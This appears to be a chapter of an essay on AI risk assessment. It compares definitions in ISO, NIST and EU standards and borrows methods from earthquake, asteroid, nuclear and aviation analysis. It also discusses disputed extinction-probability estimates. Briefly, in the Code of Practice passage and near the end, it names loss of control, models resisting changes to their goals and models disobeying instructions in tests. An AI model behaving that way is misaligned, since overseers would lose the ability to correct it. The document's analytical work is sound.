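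### Four definitions of risk

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as a combination of the "probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and people's chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the brick apartment block, living near the fault is the hazardous situation, a rupture is the hazardous event, and the tenants' injuries are the harm. The guide has no separate term for vulnerability, because a weakness such as old brickwork is already counted in both the probability and the severity of injuries.

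The word "combination" in the definition allows methods other than multiplying probability by severity. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of one death and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ten thousand deaths both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, but an assessor can still rate the larger disaster as the greater risk.

Guide 51 differs from earthquake practice in its order of remedies. A designer should first try to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the product, then add guards, and rely on warnings and instructions only for what remains. This is because guards fail, people get around them, and users ignore instructions. Unlike an earthquake engineer, an AI developer can take the first step of removing or reducing the hazard itself.

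ISO also has a quite different definition of risk, which starts from an organisation rather than a victim. ISO 31000, a 2018 standard on managing risks of every kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". In the notes to ISO's risk vocabulary, which InterPARES Trust reproduces in its terminology database, an effect is any deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected, and the objectives may concern money, health and safety or the environment. So the possibility of selling two million subscriptions is a risk for a company that hopes to sell one million. Organisations are supposed to use ISO 31000 together with ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 guidance on AI, and to look for risks by examining their objectives for AI and what might affect those objectives, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* explains.

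Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer Guide 51 to ISO 31000. They point out that many experts object to counting good outcomes as risks, and that ISO 31000 is mainly about risks to an organisation, whereas advanced AI also puts society at risk. The second point seems weightier to me, since a company can always ignore good outcomes when it calculates risk.

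ISO 31000 allows a developer to adopt "nobody outside the company comes to harm" as an objective but does not require it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework measures risk by how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Following ISO 31000, it allows those consequences to be good or bad. It lists harms to people and ecosystems alongside harms to organisations, but does not prescribe how much risk anyone should tolerate.

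The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, takes its definition of risk almost word for word from Guide 51. But the act never defines harm, although its purpose is to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. An engineer can rank a broken wrist below a broken neck, but an assessor who compares a broken wrist with a secret search of somebody's messages has to make a judgment about rights, even with better data.

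| Text | What "risk" means | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Benefits, and harms other than those to health, property and the environment |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives | People outside the organisation, unless it makes their welfare an objective |
| NIST framework | Probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad | How much risk is too much |
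| EU AI Act | Probability of harm combined with its severity | What counts as harm |

These definitions, like the disaster planners' equation, have no term for intent. If burglars and burst pipes damage a row of shops equally often and equally badly, the risk from each is the same.

### The European standard in December 2026

*AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), a draft by the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, supplies the missing definition of harm. It takes its definitions of hazard and risk from Guide 51 but redefines harm to include interference with fundamental rights. Such interference counts as harm even if the person loses nothing and never learns of it, as with covert surveillance. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can injure people, damage their health or interfere with their rights.

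The committee declined to write the standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the particular European context, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024). The resulting draft is much closer to product safety than to ISO 31000. It is for companies that provide AI systems, and it expressly does not cover "managing risk faced by organizations". It sets no level of acceptable risk, so those companies must set their own criteria.

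The standard is late. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the AI standards and then its August 2025 deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Partly for that reason, the EU amended the act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as screening job applicants now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already have safety laws apply from 2 August 2028.

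The draft entered its enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. The German public could comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, so the standard was still a draft in early December 2026. By October, only one harmonised standard for the AI Act had come out, on quality management.

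CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to save time on AI standards. A draft that does well at the enquiry stage can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If that happens here, companies may have to use a first edition with known, uncorrected faults.

### Where human intention comes in

The definitions of risk leave out intent, but the standards do address it, mainly as misuse. Guide 51 tells standards writers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The users it mentions are elderly people, children and people with disabilities, and its only concrete example of misuse is swallowing bleach. The wording was evidently meant for accidents, but it also covers deliberate harm that is easy to predict, such as burglars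 using crowbars.

The AI Act has a similar definition and adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. According to a note in *AI Risk Management*, foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". This still doesn't clearly include crime, because people can misuse a system intentionally without meaning any harm. For example, a nurse in a hurry might knowingly skip a check that the software requires. A company could plan for that kind of misuse, ignore criminals and still claim to have considered intentional misuse. Another note includes cyber threats among possible hazards, which covers at least one kind of crime.

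Misuse is also hard to define for a general-purpose chatbot, because it hardly has a proper use. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general models have so many applications that nobody can assess their risks without first narrowing the conditions of use. She proposes adapting the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the conditions in which the car should work properly. A maker might specify dry motorways in daylight, for example, and assess the hazards there. If a company advertises a chatbot for nearly everything, an assessor has no such boundary.

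Khlaaf also objects that writers on AI use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. She uses the first two much as Guide 51 does. One of her examples of a hazard is a language model that produces text biased against some groups. She rates its severity as "critical", because discrimination or incitement could injure several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten. "Threat" is a security term for an event that could affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as theft of the model. Khlaaf accepts that a threat can also lead to a hazard or count as one.

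Her distinction follows the older separation of safety from security. Safety engineers try to keep a system from harming the world, while security engineers protect the system from attackers and other outside threats. NIST likewise lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate qualities of trustworthy AI and discusses adversarial use under the second, while the AI Act has a separate cybersecurity requirement. This separation can miss people who use a system as designed but for a bad purpose. They have not attacked the system, so a security team may see nothing wrong, and a safety team may overlook them if it thinks of misuse as accidental.

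Khlaaf criticises AI researchers for equating safety with alignment, which roughly means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She regards alignment as a kind of system requirement, like requiring a self-driving car to move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement for the same car is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. The car could move into the correct lane, as its designers intended, and still cause a crash.

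The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models explicitly cover malicious use. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread widely and seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, rights or society. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that developers of such models can sign. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Unlike a weapons attack, loss of control could happen without anyone intending it, but signatories assess both through the same process. That process includes considering how many malicious actors there might be and what motivates them, as well as the model's own tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals.

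Companies that sign the code also commit to assigning four responsibilities for these risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, finds precedents for this commitment in other safety-critical industries. Signing the code does not bring the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

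### A chatbot that helps a fraudster

Suppose a man uses a general-purpose chatbot to write fluent, polite messages to pensioners in the style of their bank. Some of the pensioners send him their savings, though his own clumsy messages would have fooled none of them.

An assessor who follows Guide 51 has to identify the harm, and even this step is open to argument. Stolen savings don't clearly count as "damage to property", though the shock of losing them could damage a victim's health. Under *AI Risk Management*, the theft might count as interference with the right to property, but the draft also notes that only states are legally responsible for protecting some rights.

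Next comes the hazard. At least three things are a "potential source of harm" here, and the choice affects who has to do something.

| What the assessor calls the hazard | Who must act first | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability to write convincing messages | The developer | Train the model to refuse such requests, or leave the ability out |
| The model's release | The developer and companies that sell access | Check who the customers are, watch for bulk fraud, delay or restrict access |
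| The fraudster | Police, banks and telephone companies | Arrest him, block his messages, hold suspicious payments |

If the fraudster is the hazard, the developer is much like the landlord near the fault. It can't change the fraudster, so it can only limit the damage, and other people have to do most of the work. If the ability is the hazard, the developer is like the maker of a machine that can crush a hand, and Guide 51 requires it to start with the design. Anyone who treats AI misuse as a kind of natural hazard is therefore taking a position on who should act, possibly without realizing it.

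Treating the model's ability as the hazard has a drawback, because honest customers need the same ability. A bank, for example, would have little use for a model that couldn't write a convincing letter from a bank. The developer would probably have to keep the ability and add guards, such as refusals and a system that detects one account writing the same letter to hundreds of people. Controlling the release no longer works once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, because it can't recall them.

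The assessor can avoid choosing by using more of Guide 51's terms. The ability is the hazard, the release exposes pensioners to it and so creates a hazardous situation, the fraudster's campaign is the hazardous event, and the lost savings are the harm. The developer, the bank and the police can each interrupt this sequence at a different point. This is the most accurate description of the case, but a standard usually addresses only one of these parties. *AI Risk Management* is for providers of AI systems, so a provider could follow it fully and still leave the cheapest remedy, perhaps a one-day delay on large transfers, to the bank.

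Under ISO 31000, an assessor asks whose objectives the uncertainty affects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot makes 200 extra frauds a year possible, and that each costs the victim €3,000 and the developer €100 in complaints and legal fees. A filter that costs €100,000 a year would prevent half of them, saving the victims €300,000 but the developer only €10,000. A developer whose sole objective is profit would not buy it. A fine of €1,000 for each fraud would raise the developer's saving to €110,000 and change the decision. Under ISO 31000, the victims' losses therefore count in the developer's assessment only if the developer chooses to care about them or somebody makes it pay for them. The definition also applies to the fraudster, whose objective is to collect money and for whom the filter is a risk.

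Neither of the EU's special regimes fits this case well. A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the AI Act, and scattered frauds of this size probably do not amount to a systemic risk. Criminal law and the rules for banks would have to cover much of the case.

### Methods from nuclear power and aviation

No AI standard appears to compare AI with an earthquake, but AI standards share terms and methods with the assessment of natural hazards. The terms reached AI largely through product safety, and many of the methods came from nuclear power and aerospace. Official documents sometimes put very different dangers on one chart. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite, ranks threats from pandemics to cyberattacks by likelihood and impact, but this does not imply that the threats work in the same way.

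Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) means listing the ways harm can happen and calculating the probability and severity of each. It gained prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the emergency pump and its backup each fail once in 100 starts. If the pumps fail independently, the reactor loses its cooling about once in ten million years. If they always fail together, it does so about once in 100,000 years. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes of failure.

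Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a version of this for general-purpose AI, with a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. An assessment goes roughly like this:

1. The assessor works through the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools and access it has, looking for hazards. This should turn up dangers that a list of well-known ones would miss.
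2. The assessor traces the pathways by which each could harm society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
3. For each pathway, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions.
4. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card, which a decision-maker compares with other evidence and with criteria for acceptable risk.

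Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because they accept that there is too little history to support precise probabilities for new or rare events. They also accept that a central part of the nuclear method does not carry over to AI. Engineers assess an electricity grid by drawing its generators, lines and breakers and combining their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts in this way. Developers also keep retraining the model, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues write that, for a traditional assessor, this is like modelling a control system whose logic "could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". They say that no current method can guarantee safety.

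Multiplying broad probability bands also produces an even broader one. If a pathway has three steps, each with a probability known only to within a factor of ten, their product can vary by a factor of a thousand. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel and the likely range is narrower, but one misjudgement of the model's abilities could affect all three steps.

Touzet and colleagues say that published AI estimates tend to neglect such dependencies. Their own method combines scenario building with risk estimation. In scenario building, the assessor sets out each causal step from hazard to harm. In risk estimation, the assessor assigns the scenario a likelihood and a severity, using tools such as structured expert interviews and computer simulation. They find that developers mostly measure what their models can do and don't go on to estimate risk. A high score for persuasive writing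 is a reason for concern about the pensioners, but it does not show how many will lose money, because that also depends on how many fraudsters there are and what the banks do.

Touzet and colleagues use "threat modelling" to mean analysing scenarios in which somebody intends harm, including those in which criminals misuse a model that is working normally. Khlaaf uses the term to mean protecting a system from its surroundings. A developer that reports "threat modelling" may therefore have studied how thieves could steal its model, how fraudsters could use it, or both, and readers should check which.

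Touzet and colleagues also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the event they guard against. For instance, a regulator might require a reactor to survive a particular pipe break without asking how often such pipes break. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, with developers modelling the risks, independent experts auditing the models and regulators comparing the results with limits set in advance. But they admit that current AI systems are too opaque for strong deterministic guarantees, so AI developers can adopt only part of the five industries' approach for now, and they call for research into provably safe designs.

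Khlaaf is more sceptical of the borrowing. She considers techniques such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, unsuitable for AI because they were developed for hardware that fails at random. She would start from broader methods for whole systems, such as the US military's safety standard. Her objection is strongest when these techniques are used to estimate probabilities. A developer can map how a chatbot could lead to someone losing their savings without knowing any failure rates, and may find a good place to intervene. To estimate how often this will happen, the developer needs data on comparable events or some substitute for it. A clean record isn't enough, since Guide 51 cautions that a product with few or no accidents may still carry a high risk.

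## Where the probabilities come from

When there are no past accidents to count, as with some developers, analysts have two other sources of probabilities. They can build a physical model of how an event happens and calculate how often the event should occur, or they can ask experts for their judgement. The National Research Council sorts the evidence on terrorist threats in much the same way, into historical data, simulations and expert opinion. Most assessments mix the three, in very different proportions.

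### Counts, physics and judgement

Earthquake analysts use all three sources, though none of their physical models predicts when a fault will slip.

The probability of an asteroid impact is easier to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain how analysts estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record. People have observed thousands of small impacts, and analysts use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to large ones. To find the size at which an impact would be a global catastrophe, they calculate how much dust would darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests, using data from nuclear weapons tests and some physical assumptions. Willis and colleagues estimate that an object 30 metres across, which could destroy a city, hits about once every 100 years, and that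 one three kilometres across, which could devastate the whole planet, hits about once every ten million years. Seismologists extrapolate in a similar way with the Gutenberg–Richter law, but astronomers can also find individual asteroids and calculate their orbits.

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes the AI Incident Database, which holds more than 1,600 cases of alleged harm or near harm from AI. The cases range from a self-driving car that struck a child to a scam that used faked videos of a prime minister, and none is a catastrophe. People submit the cases by hand, mostly after the incidents have become public, so the count could rise because AI does more harm, because more people use it, or because more people send in reports.

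There are almost no physical models of AI catastrophe. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much less reliable than anything in the asteroid calculation, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of the system.

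| | Past counts | Physical model | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Good for moderate ones, thin for the largest | Good for how buildings fail, poor for when faults slip | Needed to weight competing models |
| Asteroids | Good for small impacts, a few traces of large ones | Good for orbits and energy, rougher for effects on climate | Needed mainly for the consequences |
| AI | Patchy for lesser harms, none for catastrophes | Almost none | Needed for nearly everything |

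Even a good count of past cases is useful only if they resemble the one in question. Statisticians call these cases a reference class. A car insurer might use all the drivers in a customer's city, or only those of the same age, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimated risk by 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. These give very different rates, and none of them is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

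### What 200,000 years of survival can show

The fact that an event has never happened can sometimes help an analyst estimate its probability. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use humanity's survival so far to limit how high the rate of extinction from natural causes could be. The record of survival covers every natural danger at once, including any that nobody has thought of. Adding up the separate risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known dangers would leave those out.

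Suppose that natural causes have the same chance of ending humanity every year. Then

chance of surviving t years = exp(−μt),

where μ is the yearly rate of extinction. It is the return-period formula again, with humanity in place of a building. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 10,000, μt would be 20 and the chance of lasting this long would be exp(−20), or about two in a billion. At a rate of 1 in a million, the chance would be 82%, so our survival would be no surprise.

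To bound μ, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues choose the lowest probability of survival they will accept as plausible and solve for μ. For a probability of one in ten, the bound is ln(10)/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000. They also calculate bounds for a probability of one in a million and for longer records.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate that gives a 1-in-10 chance of surviving this long | Yearly rate that gives a 1-in-a-million chance |
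|---|---|---|---|
| Human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The true rate could be far below any of these. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of extinction over a century is about 0.1%, and only one such species in ten would have lasted 200,000 years. This doesn't mean that there is a 10% chance that the true rate is higher.

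Only species that survive can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If science takes a very long time to develop, every species that dates its own fossils will find a long record, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a random waiting time before a species can study its own past. In their simplest model, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however long the average wait. This is because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, so they would find short records. The bounds fail only if early science is almost impossible, for example if every species needs nearly 200,000 years to develop it. The researchers find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they spread in Europe.

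They also compared the bound with the frequency of known dangers. Most are far rarer than the bound allows, but by one estimate supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years. That doesn't contradict the bound, because such an eruption need not kill everybody. The most severe eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and people in southern Africa did well before and after it.

This bound doesn't limit the risk from AI, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Chatbots have been widely used for about four years. An extinction rate of ln(10)/4, or 0.58 a year, would leave a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, and it corresponds to a 44% chance of extinction each year. Four years of survival therefore rule out only very high rates, and only if the chatbots of 2022 were as dangerous as the systems of 2026.

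The longer record of human survival doesn't help estimate the risk from AI either. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' formula for rates that change over time, the bound applies to the average rate. As an unrealistic example, suppose the extinction rate from AI had been 0.1 a year for the past four years and nothing had threatened humanity before that. The average over 200,000 years would be 1 in 500,000 a year, well below the bound of 1 in 87,000.

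The bound is more useful when people make a natural danger worse. Someone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease at more than 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have raised that chance at least 14-fold.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit that this relies "far more on speculation". They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, even the lower odds imply a risk of extinction more than four times the loosest natural bound. But the odds are Kennedy's personal judgement and the one in a thousand is an assumption, so this comparison has a much weaker basis than the natural bound.

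### A rate that jumped in October

Data breaches in Japan show how quickly a count can go out of date. Companies there must report breaches of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, but 830 in the first 16 days of October.

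An analyst who assumed a constant rate in June would have expected about 100 reports in those 16 days. If the reports were independent, chance would typically move that figure up or down by about ten, the square root of 100, which is far too little to explain the 830 reports. A different baseline doesn't explain much more of the difference, as the table shows using further figures from Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

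| Baseline | Reports expected in 16 days | Actual reports as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026: 1,256 reports | 55 | 15 |
| Spring 2026: just under 200 a month | About 100 | 8 |
| September 2026: 303 reports | 162 | 5 |

The analyst cannot predict future reports just from knowing that the rate has changed. December would bring about 200 reports if the rate returned to its spring level, and about 1,600 if it stayed at its October level. If reports kept growing as they did between September and October, roughly fivefold in a month, there would be about 45,000. To choose among these forecasts, the analyst has to know why the number rose, which the count does not show.

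It also does not show how many separate attacks took place. One attack on a cloud provider can expose the data of many customers, each of which may file a report. The same commission's *FY2024 annual report summary* attributes 2,745 reports to a single attack on MKSystem, which runs personnel software for other firms. That is more than the 2,094 reports of unauthorised access from April to mid-October 2026. An analyst would have to group the reports by attack before estimating how often attacks occur. Seismologists remove aftershocks from their catalogues for a similar reason.

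The figures also don't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to AI. *Double Trouble* describes a widespread belief that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, because such tools are good at finding weaknesses in software, but it gives no count of AI-assisted breaches. The figures date each breach by when it was reported, so some of the October breaches may have begun earlier. They leave out financial and telecommunications firms. A surge in AI-assisted hacking could explain the rise, but so could a few successful attacks on shared suppliers.

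A constant rate is a poor assumption for AI in general, because developers keep releasing new models and METR, an independent evaluator, has found that progress in AI has sped up.

### Why one assessment avoids probabilities

Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the US government commissioned an assessment that had to cover AI and natural hazards together. RAND, an American research institute, published it in 2024. In it, Willis and colleagues give a likelihood for each of six threats where they can, and say how they expect the risk to change over the next decade.

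| Threat | Likelihood | Change in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid three kilometres across | Once in about ten million years | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Constant or falling |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No figure, but human behaviour makes one more likely | Rising |
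| AI | No figure, because it is deeply uncertain and depends on human decisions | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

Only the two natural hazards have return periods, and all the risks that Willis and colleagues expect to rise depend on what people do.

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not making probabilities the main result. First, there is too little evidence, because AI is entirely new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. They doubt that structured interviews with experts, which can sometimes fill such gaps, would work for very new risks. Second, presenting six probabilities side by side would suggest that they are comparable, even though one is based on evidence from craters and another on opinions about heads of state.

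For each threat, they instead write a storyline describing how a catastrophe could unfold, how it would affect people, ecosystems and governments, and where someone could interrupt it. A reader can see from a storyline which steps are well understood and which are guesses, but can't see this from a single probability.

Officials cannot decide how much to spend from a storyline alone. The ways Willis and colleagues list to make an AI catastrophe less likely include developing safer systems and pausing AI development until there are safety protocols. A pause would mean losing a great deal of medical research as well as profit. An official who decides for or against it has to judge, at least implicitly, how likely the catastrophe is.

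### The dispute over extinction estimates

Many people give a figure for the risk from AI. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Shendruk replied that such a number is "a hunch with a percent sign". People in the field call this kind of estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it.

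Survey answers vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of the audience at a Harvard event with those of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 about extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events, spent months trying to persuade one another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds.

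| Respondents | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%, middle half from almost 0 to 1% |
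| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |

The last row concerns a much milder event. Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. A bad enough cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone. They give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the experts' mean estimate, but this shows how precisely they measured the experts' opinion, not how accurate that opinion is. They say the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

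Surveying more respondents does not necessarily add evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 question to 241 language models and concluded that their answers probably echo published polls. Human respondents read the polls too, so their answers may not be independent either. Averaging many estimates cancels independent errors, but not errors that most respondents share. Mulargia and colleagues object to averaging experts' opinions about earthquakes on similar grounds, although seismologists, unlike the respondents to AI surveys, are weighting models fitted to a catalogue of past earthquakes.

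Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory or a personal record of good forecasts. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases, and there is no reliable theory for estimating its probability. They argue that even an excellent forecasting record would not show that someone can judge very small probabilities.

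In a thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another also knows the true probability but never gives a forecast below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The Brier score, a common way to mark forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and on those the cautious one scores worse by an average of about 0.00003. Over all events, the average difference is about 0.0000003, while chance moves an individual score by about 0.3, so telling the two apart would take on the order of a trillion forecasts.

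The calculation is correct, but it depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose the cautious forecaster instead gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred forecasts of rare events could therefore reveal that the forecaster overestimates their chances. But Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that such forecasts couldn't show whether a person who is good at judging the chance of dam failures is also good at judging AI.

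Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and many forecasters belong to circles that already worry about extinction. During the tournament, few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are reasons the estimates might be too low, but they set those aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI.

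Much of the disagreement is about that burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader commented under the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone knows that restrictions would raise it.

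Probabilities for AI risk also depend on what the forecaster assumes people will do. An analyst can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human action, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that. Two forecasters could therefore give probabilities of 3% and 20% only because the first assumes strict regulation and the second assumes none.

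### Deciding without a reliable figure

Defenders of the estimates reply that people who refuse to give a number still act on an implicit one. Words like "negligible" and "unlikely" also express probabilities, but a listener can't tell whether "unlikely" means one in five or one in a thousand. A stated number lets others ask what evidence would change it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the crowd's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. That war also had no close precedent, but it resembled earlier wars far more than extinction caused by AI would resemble any past event.

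A decision often requires only a rough estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost €100 trillion, about a year of the world's output, and that a safeguard would cut its probability by a tenth. If the safeguard costs €1 billion a year, it is worth buying when the yearly probability of the catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. The medians from the 2022 tournament, spread evenly over the years to 2100, are about 1 in 20,000 a year for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,600 for the AI experts.

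| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Worth buying if the yearly probability exceeds | By the superforecasters' median | By the AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 1 in 100,000 | Buy | Buy |
| €1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Do not buy | Buy |
| €10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | Do not buy | Do not buy |

An official could therefore decide on the cheapest and most expensive safeguards without deciding which group to believe, since only the decision on the middle one depends on the dispute. These answers depend on the monetary value assigned to the catastrophe. Counting every future generation might make the loss a thousand times larger, and then both medians would justify all three safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. Their worry is justified for the most expensive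 measures, but it is not a reason to reject the cheap ones.

Defenders can also point out that some possible natural disasters have no precedent. The National Research Council describes one in the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers, east of San Francisco. Farmland there lies below sea level, behind about 1,800 kilometres of fragile levees and canals that farmers built mostly in the late nineteenth century. The delta is close to the San Andreas fault system. A strong earthquake could breach many kilometres of levee and let salt water flow in from the bay, towards the intakes of an aqueduct that supplies 60 percent of the Los Angeles region's fresh water. If this happened after the spring snowmelt, the water might not flow south again for nine months.

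Nothing like this has ever happened there, so there are no past cases to count. The council warns that for such chains of events, small changes in the assumptions can alter the estimated risk by orders of magnitude, and it considers the case as hard to analyse as terrorism. Even single natural hazards can be this uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two estimates of how often supervolcanoes erupt, once every 1.1 million years and once every 17,000 years, which differ by a factor of about 65. Lack of data is therefore a problem for some natural hazards as well as for AI.

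But an analyst can divide the delta disaster into steps that people have studied. Seismologists have a catalogue of earthquakes on nearby faults, engineers can test how levees respond to shaking, and hydrologists can calculate how far the salt would spread. The council quotes JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense. JASON concluded that nobody can validate a model of a rare event that has never occurred, and recommended working on "smaller, well-defined, testable pieces of the larger problem". Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend forecasting nearer events in AI, such as its effects on jobs, where forecasters can build up a record.

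Researchers can divide some AI risks in this way. For a pandemic engineered with AI's help, they can test how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, and epidemiologists can estimate how fast a known virus would spread. Loss of control is harder to divide. Researchers can test whether today's models disobey instructions in a trial, but the estimate also depends on how more capable models that nobody has built would behave.

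## When the source of the risk reacts to the assessment

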